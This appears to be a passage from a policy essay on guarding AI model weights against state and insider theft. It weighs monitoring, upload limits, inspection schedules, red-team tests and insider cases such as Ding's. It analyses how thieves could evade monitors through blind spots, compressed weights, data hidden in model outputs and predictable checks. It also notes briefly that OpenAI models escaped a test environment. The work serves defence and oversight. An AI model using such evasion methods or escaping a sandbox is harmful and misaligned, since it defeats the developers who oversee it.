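*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula that counts in whole days. It assumes, for illustration, a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, which would let the 93-day copy succeed about 91 per cent of the time. If m were instead chosen to match the 122-day median that Mandiant reported for espionage, the copy would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of detection, which no developer can measure directly.

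If assessments took place every three years, a 93-day theft that began at a random time would have less than a 9 per cent chance of overlapping with one.

The constant chance of detection is also a simplification, because faster copying is usually easier to detect. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. A monitor that detects large transfers might catch the 2.2-hour copy within minutes, but people would still have to respond in time, or the system would have to cut the connection automatically. Detection and response together would have to take under an hour on average to stop nine in ten of these fast thefts.

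Now suppose that the monitor cannot see some methods of theft at all. If b is the share of methods in this blind spot and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of an unseen theft becomes:

b + (1 − b)e^(−t/m)

The table shows the result with no blind spot and with b = 0.2.

| Copying time | m = 14 days, no blind spot | m = 14 days, b = 0.2 | m = 1 day, no blind spot | m = 1 day, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
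| 2.2 hours | 99% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| 9.3 days | 52% | 61% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 93 days | 0.1% | 20% | under 0.1% | 20% |

With the blind spot, the 93-day copy succeeds 20 per cent of the time whether the average delay is 14 days or one day, because checking more often reduces only the second part of the formula.

Twenty per cent is also too optimistic for a state attacker, who wouldn't pick a method at random. An attacker who had studied the monitor would look for a method in its blind spot and wait until one was available. For that attacker, b is better understood as the chance of finding such a method. A team with several years to search might well find one even if the monitor covered 99 per cent of possible methods.

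### Limiting how fast data can leave

The developer can also make the copying take longer. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed capping the data that can leave the servers running a model. The idea works because a model's weights are enormous compared with the text it sends out. If all the answers a model ever sends out come to less data than its weights, the developer can set a limit that customers will never notice but that prevents a thief from getting a full copy out, even after taking over every server.

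Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take at least 100 days, and longer if customers used some of the capacity. Rinberg says Anthropic has adopted such limits.

This protection doesn't depend on detecting the thief, so it also covers methods the monitor would miss, as long as the data has to pass through the limited connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, since an intruder could change a software setting. Developers would set the limit based on the model's size and the attacker they expected. The standard requires other controls if the model isn't much larger than the output that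 has to leave.

Greenblatt, who is not a security specialist, estimated about a 25 per cent chance that the idea would cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He was most uncertain about how much text a leading model would produce over its lifetime, which developers can estimate much better than outsiders. The margin is probably smaller for a cheap, popular model that produces far more text relative to its size.

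A developer who compresses the model's answers before sending them can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shrank answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by having a model rewrite them concisely first, though customers would then receive the shorter version. But a thief can also compress the weights. Developers avoid extreme compression because it makes a model slow or costly to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. Shrinking the files to a tenth of their size would turn the table's 93-day copy into the 9.3-day one. With m = 14 days and no blind spot, the thief's chance of success would rise from 0.1 to 52 per cent.

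The thief might also hide data inside the model's ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trusted machine repeat some of the model's work and compare the results. The thief would then have to risk detection or hide much less data in each answer. They calculate that this could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

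They also distinguish thefts by how much time there is to respond. A very fast theft is over before anyone can act. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it, and one that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Limits and output checks can slow a theft down, which makes even a mediocre monitor more useful.

A physical limit also suits certification. During a visit, an assessor can trace the cables and test the hardware's maximum speed, and an automated meter can record the total every day afterwards. The assessor would still have to find every other way out, including backup systems, office connections and disks that someone could carry out.

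### An attacker who knows the timetable

So far we have assumed that the theft begins at a random moment, but a patient attacker can choose when to begin. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender who compete for control of a resource such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost, and neither player can see who is in control without moving. Each tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while limiting the total cost of their moves.

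If the defender rebuilds every server on the first of each month, an attacker who learns this can break in again right afterwards and control the servers for almost the entire month. The defender can prevent this only by rebuilding so often that breaking in again is not worth it to the attacker.

If the defender instead rebuilds at random times, with the same chance on any day, the attacker cannot use the date of the last rebuild to predict the next. The attacker's best response is then to break in at regular intervals, as it would without watching the defender. If both sides move every 30 days on average, the attacker controls the servers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with almost all of the time under the monthly timetable.

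The best timing depends on whether the attacker can observe the defender's moves. Against an attacker who can't, van Dijk and colleagues found that evenly spaced moves with a random start did at least as well as the irregular schedules they analysed. Against an observant attacker, simulated defenders did better still by waiting for a fixed period and then a random one after each move. A state inside a developer's network may be able to read the security team's calendar, so the developer should plan for an observant attacker.

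The game *FlipIt* is a common starting point for models of long intrusions. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, uses the version with evenly spaced moves because it resembles regular defensive checks. Real checks are weaker than these moves, though, because a move in *FlipIt* always evicts the opponent, while someone reviewing logs may miss the intruder.

A more serious difference is that the defender in *FlipIt* recovers everything by taking back control, whereas taking back a server does not recover weights that have already been copied. Van Dijk and colleagues say their model suits an attacker who wants lasting control rather than one with a "one-time mission". Stealing weights is such a mission. An attacker who controlled the servers for 5 per cent of the year would do badly in the game, but would have 18 days, more than enough time to copy a terabyte over a fast connection.

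Evicting a thief doesn't always undo their progress, either. An intruder who has copied half the weights before the developer rebuilds the servers can come back later for the other half. Greenblatt suggests regularly rearranging the numbers inside the model, in ways that don't affect its answers, so that pieces copied at different times won't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement, though reassembling a whole model was much harder than reassembling one part.

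*FlipIt* still gives a good reason not to publish the dates of checks. For weights, though, a developer should judge a schedule by the longest time it leaves an intruder to copy them, which matters much more than the share of time the intruder is in control.

### The case for surprise inspections

Economists and mathematicians have studied a similar problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. They model it as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make sure that another party follows the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications from disarmament treaties to insurance and environmental protection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains that the inspector would prefer to deter violations, and otherwise wants the best chance of detecting them as soon as possible.

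Deterrence depends on the gain g from an undetected violation, the loss L if the inspector detects it, and the chance c of detection. A violator can expect to lose more than they gain when cL is greater than (1 − c)g, or equivalently when c is greater than g/(g + L).

A 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter an AI developer that could save $1 million by neglecting its controls but would lose $9 million if an inspector found out. A foreign state might value the weights at $1 billion and lose only $10 million worth of tools and access if the developer discovered the operation, so deterring it would take a 99 per cent chance of detection. Occasional surprise inspections could therefore stop a developer from neglecting its controls without deterring a foreign state from trying to steal the weights.

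Unannounced visits could make spying harder, because an intruder who doesn't know the date can't stop copying the weights and remove their tools beforehand.

A field experiment in fish markets provides some evidence that people exploit predictable inspections. Inspectors enforcing a ban on selling hake visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, while mystery shoppers recorded what vendors did. According to *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide illegal fish under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement. In markets with predictable visits, freezing the fish, another way around the ban, also rose from 7.2 per cent to 10 per cent during the month, so vendors had probably learned the pattern.

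Frequent visits made the problem worse because they gave the vendors more chances to learn the schedule. An intruder could likewise learn the schedule of an automated scan that runs at the same hour every third day, the longest interval FedRAMP allows some cloud providers. This is less of a problem for a system that records events continuously, since it leaves no gap between checks to exploit. The comparison is also limited because the fish vendors were hiding their own violations, whereas an AI developer usually wants the inspector to find the thief.

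Scheduled reviews still have a purpose. Using a mathematical model, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) found in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that periodic reviews work best when the inspector mainly wants information about quality, and random inspections at a constant rate work best when the aim is to give a company a reason to maintain it. A regulator of AI developers would want both the information and the incentive, so it could announce the long visit, for which engineers need to prepare demonstrations and documents, and send a small team without warning to collect logs and test a few controls.

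### When most alarms are false

Every check can raise a false alarm, so frequent checks have a drawback that the formula for hidden failures does not include. If a daily check wrongly reports an intruder 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a yearly check with the same error rate.

A monitor's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones because intrusions are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. Suppose a detector flags all 20, along with one harmless record in every 100,000, or about ten a day. Even then, a third of its alarms are false. If it catches only 70 per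 cent of the attack records, 14 of its 24 alarms are real, or 58 per cent. If there are 100 false alarms a day for two real intrusions, only about 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

An AI developer might face one slow thief rather than two intrusions a day. Suppose its systems record a million events a day, ten of them caused by the thief, and its monitor flags 70 per cent of those ten and one in every 10,000 harmless events. Its analysts would receive about seven real alarms and 100 false ones a day. If each alarm took half an hour to investigate, the work would take more than 53 hours a day, or about seven people working full shifts. If they investigated every alarm properly, they would very probably catch the thief on the first day. But if the thief slowed down to one event a day, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

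People also stop trusting alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson cites studies of power station and factory operators suggesting that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. If the State Department's analysts had stopped trusting their alarms, they might have dismissed the alert that exposed the Microsoft intruders in 2023.

The developer can make the monitor less sensitive, but this lowers p and leaves intruders hidden for longer. The developer can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every alarm is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the monitor useless. Waiting is reasonable if the theft takes 93 days but could be disastrous if it takes 2.2 hours. A developer that limits outgoing data therefore has more time to gather evidence before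 it shuts anything down.

An alarm that judges each piece of text separately will eventually flag innocent traffic if it runs for long enough. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that instead adds up weak evidence after every answer a model gives, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs. In trials on four models, it raised no false alarms and quickly caught the less informed of two simulated attackers, but it missed some very slow leaks by the better-informed one. The guarantee holds only while normal traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the test. A developer that often changes its models or software would have to recalibrate it, and if an intruder were already present at that point, the test might treat the intruder's activity as normal.

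Developers can also reduce false alarms by giving people and programs fewer legitimate reasons to access the weights. Brown and colleagues point out that the servers that run a model do one narrow job, so unusual behaviour should be easier to recognise there than on an office network, although changes in customer demand can hide some of it. If only 1,000 events a day involved the weights, the monitor that wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about once every ten days, and analysts could treat every alarm as a possible theft.

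## Does testing by simulated attack close the gap?

Nobody knows how likely an AI developer's monitors are to catch a state attacker, but the developer could begin to find out by paying skilled people to attack it. In a simulated attack, a hired or official team tries to break in as a real attacker would. Like a CMMC assessment, such a test usually takes place only every few years. But the testers try to defeat the controls rather than check them against a list, so the result is direct evidence about whether the controls would stop the stated attacker.

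### Mock assaults on nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged armed mock attacks on commercial nuclear plants since 1991. These force-on-force exercises are based on the design basis threat, a written description of the attacker a plant must be able to defeat. The public version, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives who are willing to die. They may also use vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, and an insider may disable alarms for them.

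Inspectors study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. With advice from serving special forces, they design assaults to exploit the weaknesses they find. A trained mock force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One group of guards defends against the attack while another continues to protect the plant. The NRC gives notice partly so that the plant can arrange both groups safely, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In 2006, GAO reported that plants received eight to 12 weeks' notice.

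GAO's auditors watched one exercise at a plant with cameras, concrete barriers and bullet-resistant guard posts similar to those at other plants. Attackers entered the protected area in all three assaults and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. In two of the assaults, guards left posts covering a hole in the perimeter after counting as many attackers as the design basis threat allowed for. An inspector with a checklist would have recorded the posts and cameras as present, but probably only a simulated attack would have revealed that guards stopped watching once they had counted the expected number of attackers.

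NRC inspectors stayed until the plant had installed more equipment. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant then defended itself adequately in a second exercise.

Results have improved. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. At the time, each plant held an exercise about every eight years. Congress has since required one at least every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* shows that the agency ran 33 exercises in 2025 and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025.

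The improvement is probably real, since the NRC also made the specified attacker stronger after 2001. But plants have had seven three-year cycles to learn how the exercises run. In 2003, GAO found that plants used more guards during exercises than on a normal day, and in 2006 it found that attacks typically began soon after the agreed start time.

Recent changes will make the exercises less independent. In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners let plants take a larger part in writing the attack scenarios. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the plant will run a single exercise itself and the NRC will only observe (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The commissioners also decided that results should focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. NRC staff had argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that flaws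 in the simulation could distort the outcome (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). But the staff wanted the NRC to keep running the exercises, and to run two per inspection because one might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the switch to plant-run exercises "legally dubious". When the industry proposed something similar in the late 1990s, David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's exercises, dismissed it as "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The commissioners have told staff to adjust oversight promptly if security declines, but a decline will be harder to detect if plants run their own tests and nobody rates the results.

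The exercises also leave out the attacker who matters most for model weights. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts plants from having to protect themselves against a foreign government. When the commissioners revised the design basis threat, the description of the attackers plants must defend against, in 2003, they removed two weapons that their staff had recommended including. One commissioner considered these weapons typical of an enemy state, and another asked whether a private guard force could reasonably defend against them. GAO concluded that the description might reflect what plants could be expected to defend against rather than what terrorists could do. A regulator of AI developers would be similarly tempted to define a state attacker as one that the developers could afford to stop.

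### Hacking banks with permission

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks to test their defenses against hackers through "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) can change this interval for banks it supervises. The testing method comes from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

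An outside intelligence firm first studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, vulnerable systems and revealing posts by employees. It also works out which groups might attack the bank and how. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, one of which may use methods that no attacker has yet tried. A separate team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.

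Inside the bank, only a small control team and some senior managers know about the test. The security staff must treat the attack as real, so the test also measures whether they notice the attack and how they respond. If they find out beforehand, the ECB may refuse to recognise the test.

Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, so the control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. The team may not hand over the target or switch off security controls. Leg-ups avoid a weakness that GAO saw in the nuclear exercises, which end once guards stop the attackers and so may never test the inner defences. An AI developer could give testers an engineer's working account and see whether the remaining controls stop them from reaching the weights.

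Afterwards, the testers and the security staff replay the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs. The test has no pass or fail result. The ECB attests that the bank conducted the test according to the rules, so a bank whose testers reached every target could still receive an attestation. A regulator would need to see the testers' report to learn how well a developer had protected its weights from the attack.

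Testers also have to leave out some of a state's methods. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) tells banks to agree with testers on forbidden actions, such as bribing, blackmailing or threatening employees. RAND's experts thought even a criminal syndicate could probably get staff at an ordinary technology company to cooperate, so such a test omits one of the more promising routes to the weights.

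Testing live systems is risky because testers can crash them or expose confidential data. If testers stole a developer's real weights, they would create the copy the developer wanted to prevent. The target should therefore be a worthless file of the same size, stored in the same place under the same protection.

### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA also attacks organisations to test them. In early 2023 its team broke into a federal civilian agency without notice, imitating a long-term operation by a state. One purpose of these exercises is to measure dwell time (CISA, 2024).

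ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the team stayed in the agency's network for five months before revealing itself to the security staff. Five months is therefore the minimum time the agency would have taken to find the intruders on its own. A thief copying a terabyte of weights at one megabit per second would have finished in about three months. The team also left the system logs intact so that the agency could study the attack later, whereas a real intruder might have erased them.

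SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* reports that the agency failed to prevent or identify the simulated attack, had too little separation between parts of its network and did not collect logs properly. CISA then worked with the agency's security staff on improvements.

In another exercise, at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, defenders did find evidence of the team's early activity but did not act on it promptly. The team went on to take over the network and reach sensitive business systems (CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*). The organisation could have pointed an auditor to that evidence if asked only whether the monitoring worked, but the exercise showed that finding it had not stopped the attack.

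CISA also found that another firm had left a hacking tool on the organisation's systems after an earlier security assessment. A careless test can make a company easier to attack.

The exercises at these two organisations show that a team imitating a state attacker can go unnoticed for months. They can't be used to estimate how often federal agencies would miss a real one, because there are only two and CISA may prefer to publish the exercises that offer the most lessons.

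### What does a passed test prove?

If testers reach the dummy file, the developer knows that its controls would not have stopped an attacker with the same skills and access. If the testers needed help to get past some point, the result shows only that the controls beyond that point failed. Either way, the developer has found a weakness it can fix, though it needs another test to check the fix.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Even if attacks like the testers' succeed half the time, the developer has an even chance of withstanding one test and a one in eight chance of withstanding all three if tested three times. The table shows the highest success rate that would still leave the developer a 5 per cent chance of withstanding every test. It assumes that the tests are independent and the defences stay the same.

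| Tests withstood in a row | Success rate still possible | Time needed at one test every three years | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 years | 1 month |
| 3 | 63% | 9 years | 3 months |
| 10 | 26% | 30 years | 10 months |
| 59 | 5% | 177 years | About 5 years |

An AI developer rebuilds its systems so often that a test every three years would give little confidence. Monthly tests would be more useful, but some of the early results would be out of date before the developer had completed 59 tests.

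Repeating a test, however, doesn't make the testers more capable. Ten testers working for 12 weeks put in about 2.3 years of labour. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 specialists for a year, over 40 times as much, and an OC5 attacker has thousands of years of labour. A state may also have an agent on the staff or know of a flaw that the testers don't. GAO similarly said that a nuclear plant's ability to withstand an attack depends on how closely the attack resembles the one the plant prepared for.

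Leg-ups can partly make up for the difference. Testers who don't know of a secret flaw in a server can start with control of that server, as if they had exploited one. They can also start with a new employee's badge and account to imitate a planted agent. If they still can't reach the weights, the developer has evidence that the inner defences might hold after a state has broken through the outer ones. The test doesn't show how likely a state is to get that far, or whether the state knows of another flaw in the inner defences.

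Supporters of frequent testing can reply that stopping the testers matters less than measuring how often and how quickly the security staff notice them. That would replace some of the guesswork about dwell time. It would also help assess the claim that nobody has already got in, by estimating how likely a search is to find an intruder.

The estimate would be rough at first. If a developer detected seven of ten simulated intrusions, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The estimate would also probably be too high for attacks by a state, whose hackers should be harder to detect than the testers. Even so, a developer that detected only two of the ten would have good reason not to trust its searches when they found no intruders.

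### Could AI agents attack all year?

The ECB cites cost and staffing as the reasons banks aren't expected to repeat these tests more than about once every three years. AI agents could reduce both. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work for the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025. If it did the same share of the testers' work, the hours people now spend on one test every three years would be enough for one every four to seven months. Newer models are more capable, so people may need to do even less, but the developer would also have to pay for computing and for staff to supervise the agents.

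A leading AI developer could therefore probably afford to have agents attack its software all year. The agents could try to reach a dummy file after each significant change, and the developer could record whether its security staff noticed. This would catch a badly designed computing cluster much sooner than a yearly assessment would.

A hundred attacks by the same AI agent are not independent tests, because the agent may try similar methods each time and repeatedly miss the same weakness. Using models from several companies would help, as would adding human testers who have seen what the agents tried. People would also have to carry out the parts of a test that involve entering buildings or taking a job at the company being tested.

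Constant simulated attacks could also make a real one easier to miss, because security staff who see tests every week may assume that the next alarm is another test. The testers would need a complete record of each agent's actions to tell quickly whether an agent had set off an alarm. They would have to guard that record closely, since an intruder who read it would learn which weaknesses the agents had found and how to imitate one.

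The agents would need strict limits, because software that can steal a dummy file can probably steal the real weights. OpenAI's models have already escaped from one test environment. An outside body should also choose some of the targets and starting points and receive the results directly. Otherwise, a developer could run thousands of attacks a year but choose the ones it expected to withstand, as a nuclear plant could when running its own exercise.

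## Can either model catch an insider?

An insider already has what an outside attacker must steal or fake, such as a badge, a working login and perhaps a job that involves opening the weights. The US government has tried both periodic and continuous checks on insiders. For decades, it reinvestigated every several years the people who held security clearances, which allow access to secret information. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly search a person's records for signs of trouble.

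### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Under the old system, investigators re-examined people with a secret clearance every 10 years and people with a top-secret clearance every five, according to MeriTalk's *DoD personnel now receiving continuous security vetting*. Even if investigators never missed anything, a problem that arose at a random time would have stayed hidden for an average of five years for secret clearances and two and a half for top-secret ones. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, launched in 2018, aimed to replace these reinvestigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the government's largest provider of background investigations, ended requests for reinvestigations in June 2026, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026).

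The automated checks cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. In an earlier description, DCSA (2022) planned to add checks on suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. If a check produces an alert, for example about a new arrest, DCSA staff first decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps the clearance. DCSA can also help the person fix the problem.

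The government has enrolled all its national security personnel in continuous vetting, according to GAO. Jones's *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting* put the number of clearance holders at 3.7 million. Other staff are joining more slowly. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, reports that 74 per cent of the whole workforce is enrolled, but only 35 per cent of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility without access to secrets. The council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028. It rated progress on managing risk "Poor" because adoption had been too slow, although it thought the reform had made agencies much better at finding and resolving problems.

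In Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), a Pentagon official said that continuous vetting had found an employee's arrest warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before the next reinvestigation. Officials also described an alert, three days after an employee was enrolled, that revealed an investigation into ties to a terrorist organisation. A reinvestigation might not have found this for eight years.

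A person still has to review each alert. At the Department of Homeland Security, staff handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, and the average review took 13 days, long enough for an insider to send out a terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second. Staff classed 92 per cent as low-risk and 2 per cent as high-risk, which would still mean about 10,000 high-risk alerts. Jamison also reported that unresolved alerts had kept some contractors' employees from starting new jobs, and that DCSA had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. The computer system meant to support the whole process was due in 2019 and remains unfinished, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

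The early discoveries don't show how many disloyal employees the checks miss. In 2021 GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed how well the automated checks performed, although in 2017 GAO had recommended ways to measure this. The council's latest report still measures enrolment and speed rather than the share of dangerous insiders that vetting finds.

### What vetting missed about Jack Teixeira

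Jack Teixeira was a cyber apprentice in an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He took classified information from his office and posted it online, according to Military Times' *15 Air National Guardsmen disciplined in Discord server leak* (2023). The Pentagon had announced in October 2021 that continuous vetting covered all its clearance holders, so he was presumably enrolled.

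His colleagues noticed the problem before the leak became public. In the summer of 2022, they saw him reading secret intelligence he did not need for his job, and a month later they saw him taking notes on it. WKNO FM (2023) reported at least four such incidents up to January 2023. Some supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not alert security officials because they feared the officials might "overreact". According to The Independent, the Air Force's inspector general found that three people in the unit knew they had a duty to report him and intentionally did not. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Its investigators concluded that security officials would probably have restricted his access if any of the members who knew had come forward.

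Continuous vetting was poorly suited to finding Teixeira because it checks people's records outside work for trouble such as arrests and debts, and reading the wrong files doesn't show up in a police or bank database. A reinvestigation could have uncovered the incidents only if it had happened to fall in those months and his colleagues had been more candid with the investigators than they were with their own security office.

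Software that compared the files he opened with his duties might have raised an alert. A stricter access rule would have been better, since a cyber apprentice had no need to open those files. AI developers have the same choice between monitoring access and restricting it when a researcher who works on one model can also read the weights of another.

### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole designs and software for the company's AI supercomputers, though not model weights. The Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes Google's controls. The company restricted the files to employees whose duties required them, used two-factor login, logged file transfers, and had software and analysts look for suspicious activity. An assessor could have confirmed all of this, but Ding's job gave him legitimate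 access to the files.

From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded files to a personal account in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. The figure in the indictment was more than 500 files, which the Department of Justice later raised to more than 1,000.

Google did detect another upload, on 2 December 2023. Six days later, Ding told an investigator that he had made it to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google did not yet know about them. On 29 December, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. He had presented himself to investors there as the chief executive of a start-up. Google locked his laptop, searched his activity logs and found uploads going back 19 months.

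Google's logs already contained evidence of the earlier theft when it caught Ding on 8 December, so it could have found that theft three weeks sooner by searching his full history then. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this during those three weeks, after signing the statement. An AI developer should therefore treat the first sign of unauthorised copying as a reason to search everything that person has done.

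Google's building records were misleading too. Cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so a badge log can be accurate without proving that the badge's owner was there.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. His sentence was one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

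The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for 19 months, a trained one might last longer. But Ding took documents, and Google might have noticed much sooner if he had taken terabytes of weights.

### More recent cases

In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, over secrets about its Grok models. xAI said Li had admitted in writing to taking the secrets in order to bring them to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li had resigned suddenly, three days after selling about $7 million of shares. A court dismissed xAI's related claim against OpenAI because it found no plausible inference that OpenAI had induced the theft, according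 to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li's alleged copying and Ding's proven copying both took place before they resigned, so a review that starts when an employee gives notice may come too late.

Companies that specialise in security have the same problem. Peter Williams, an employee of a US defence contractor, stole eight of the company's tools for exploiting unfixed software flaws, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The thefts took place between 2022 and 2025, a period as long as a CMMC certificate lasts.

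In the most recent case, the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of illegally intercepting conversations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an encrypted recorder in an executive conference room. He is not charged with theft, and no court has convicted him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

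OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days after it was installed. Office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. As with Google's logs, the footage was apparently most useful once staff had another reason to look at it. The FBI says OpenAI then put a camera in the room and filmed him checking behind the television where the recorder had been.

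It is unclear whether a government was involved. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

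### When one copy is enough

Assessors and activity monitoring can answer different questions about people with valid access to weights.

| Question | What an assessor can establish | What monitoring can add |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the weights? | The access list is short and matches people's current jobs | Someone on the list opens them without a task that requires it |
| Can one person copy them? | The system refuses a test request that has only one approval | Two colleagues always approve each other's requests within seconds |
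| Can anyone reconstruct what happened? | Logs exist, and the people they cover cannot edit them | The logs contain a pattern that resembles theft |

Monitoring works best against an insider who has to act repeatedly. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of detecting each act, independently of the others. A thief who needs ten acts then has a 97 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 30 per cent for a thief who needs only one. Stopping Ding after his first few uploads would have protected most of the files he took, but someone stealing model weights may need only one successful copy.

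Unusual behaviour is also harder to define for people whose jobs involve handling the weights. If an engineer's job is to move weights between computing clusters, a large transfer at night may be routine. The monitor may have no earlier theft to compare it with, and the engineer probably knows what normal work looks like and could make a theft resemble it. Making the monitor more sensitive brings back the problem of false alarms.

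Developers therefore need limits that prevent the copying. They can let most researchers use a model without reading its files, cap how much data leaves the servers, and require two people to approve any export of the weights. An assessor can test these limits, for example by asking an engineer to export a dummy file without a second person's approval and checking that the system blocks it.

A rough calculation shows why the limits help. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could. If 500 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one would steal them is about 39 per cent. If only 20 people can, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If any export needs two of those 20, theft takes at least two willing people, and the chance falls to about 0.02 per cent.

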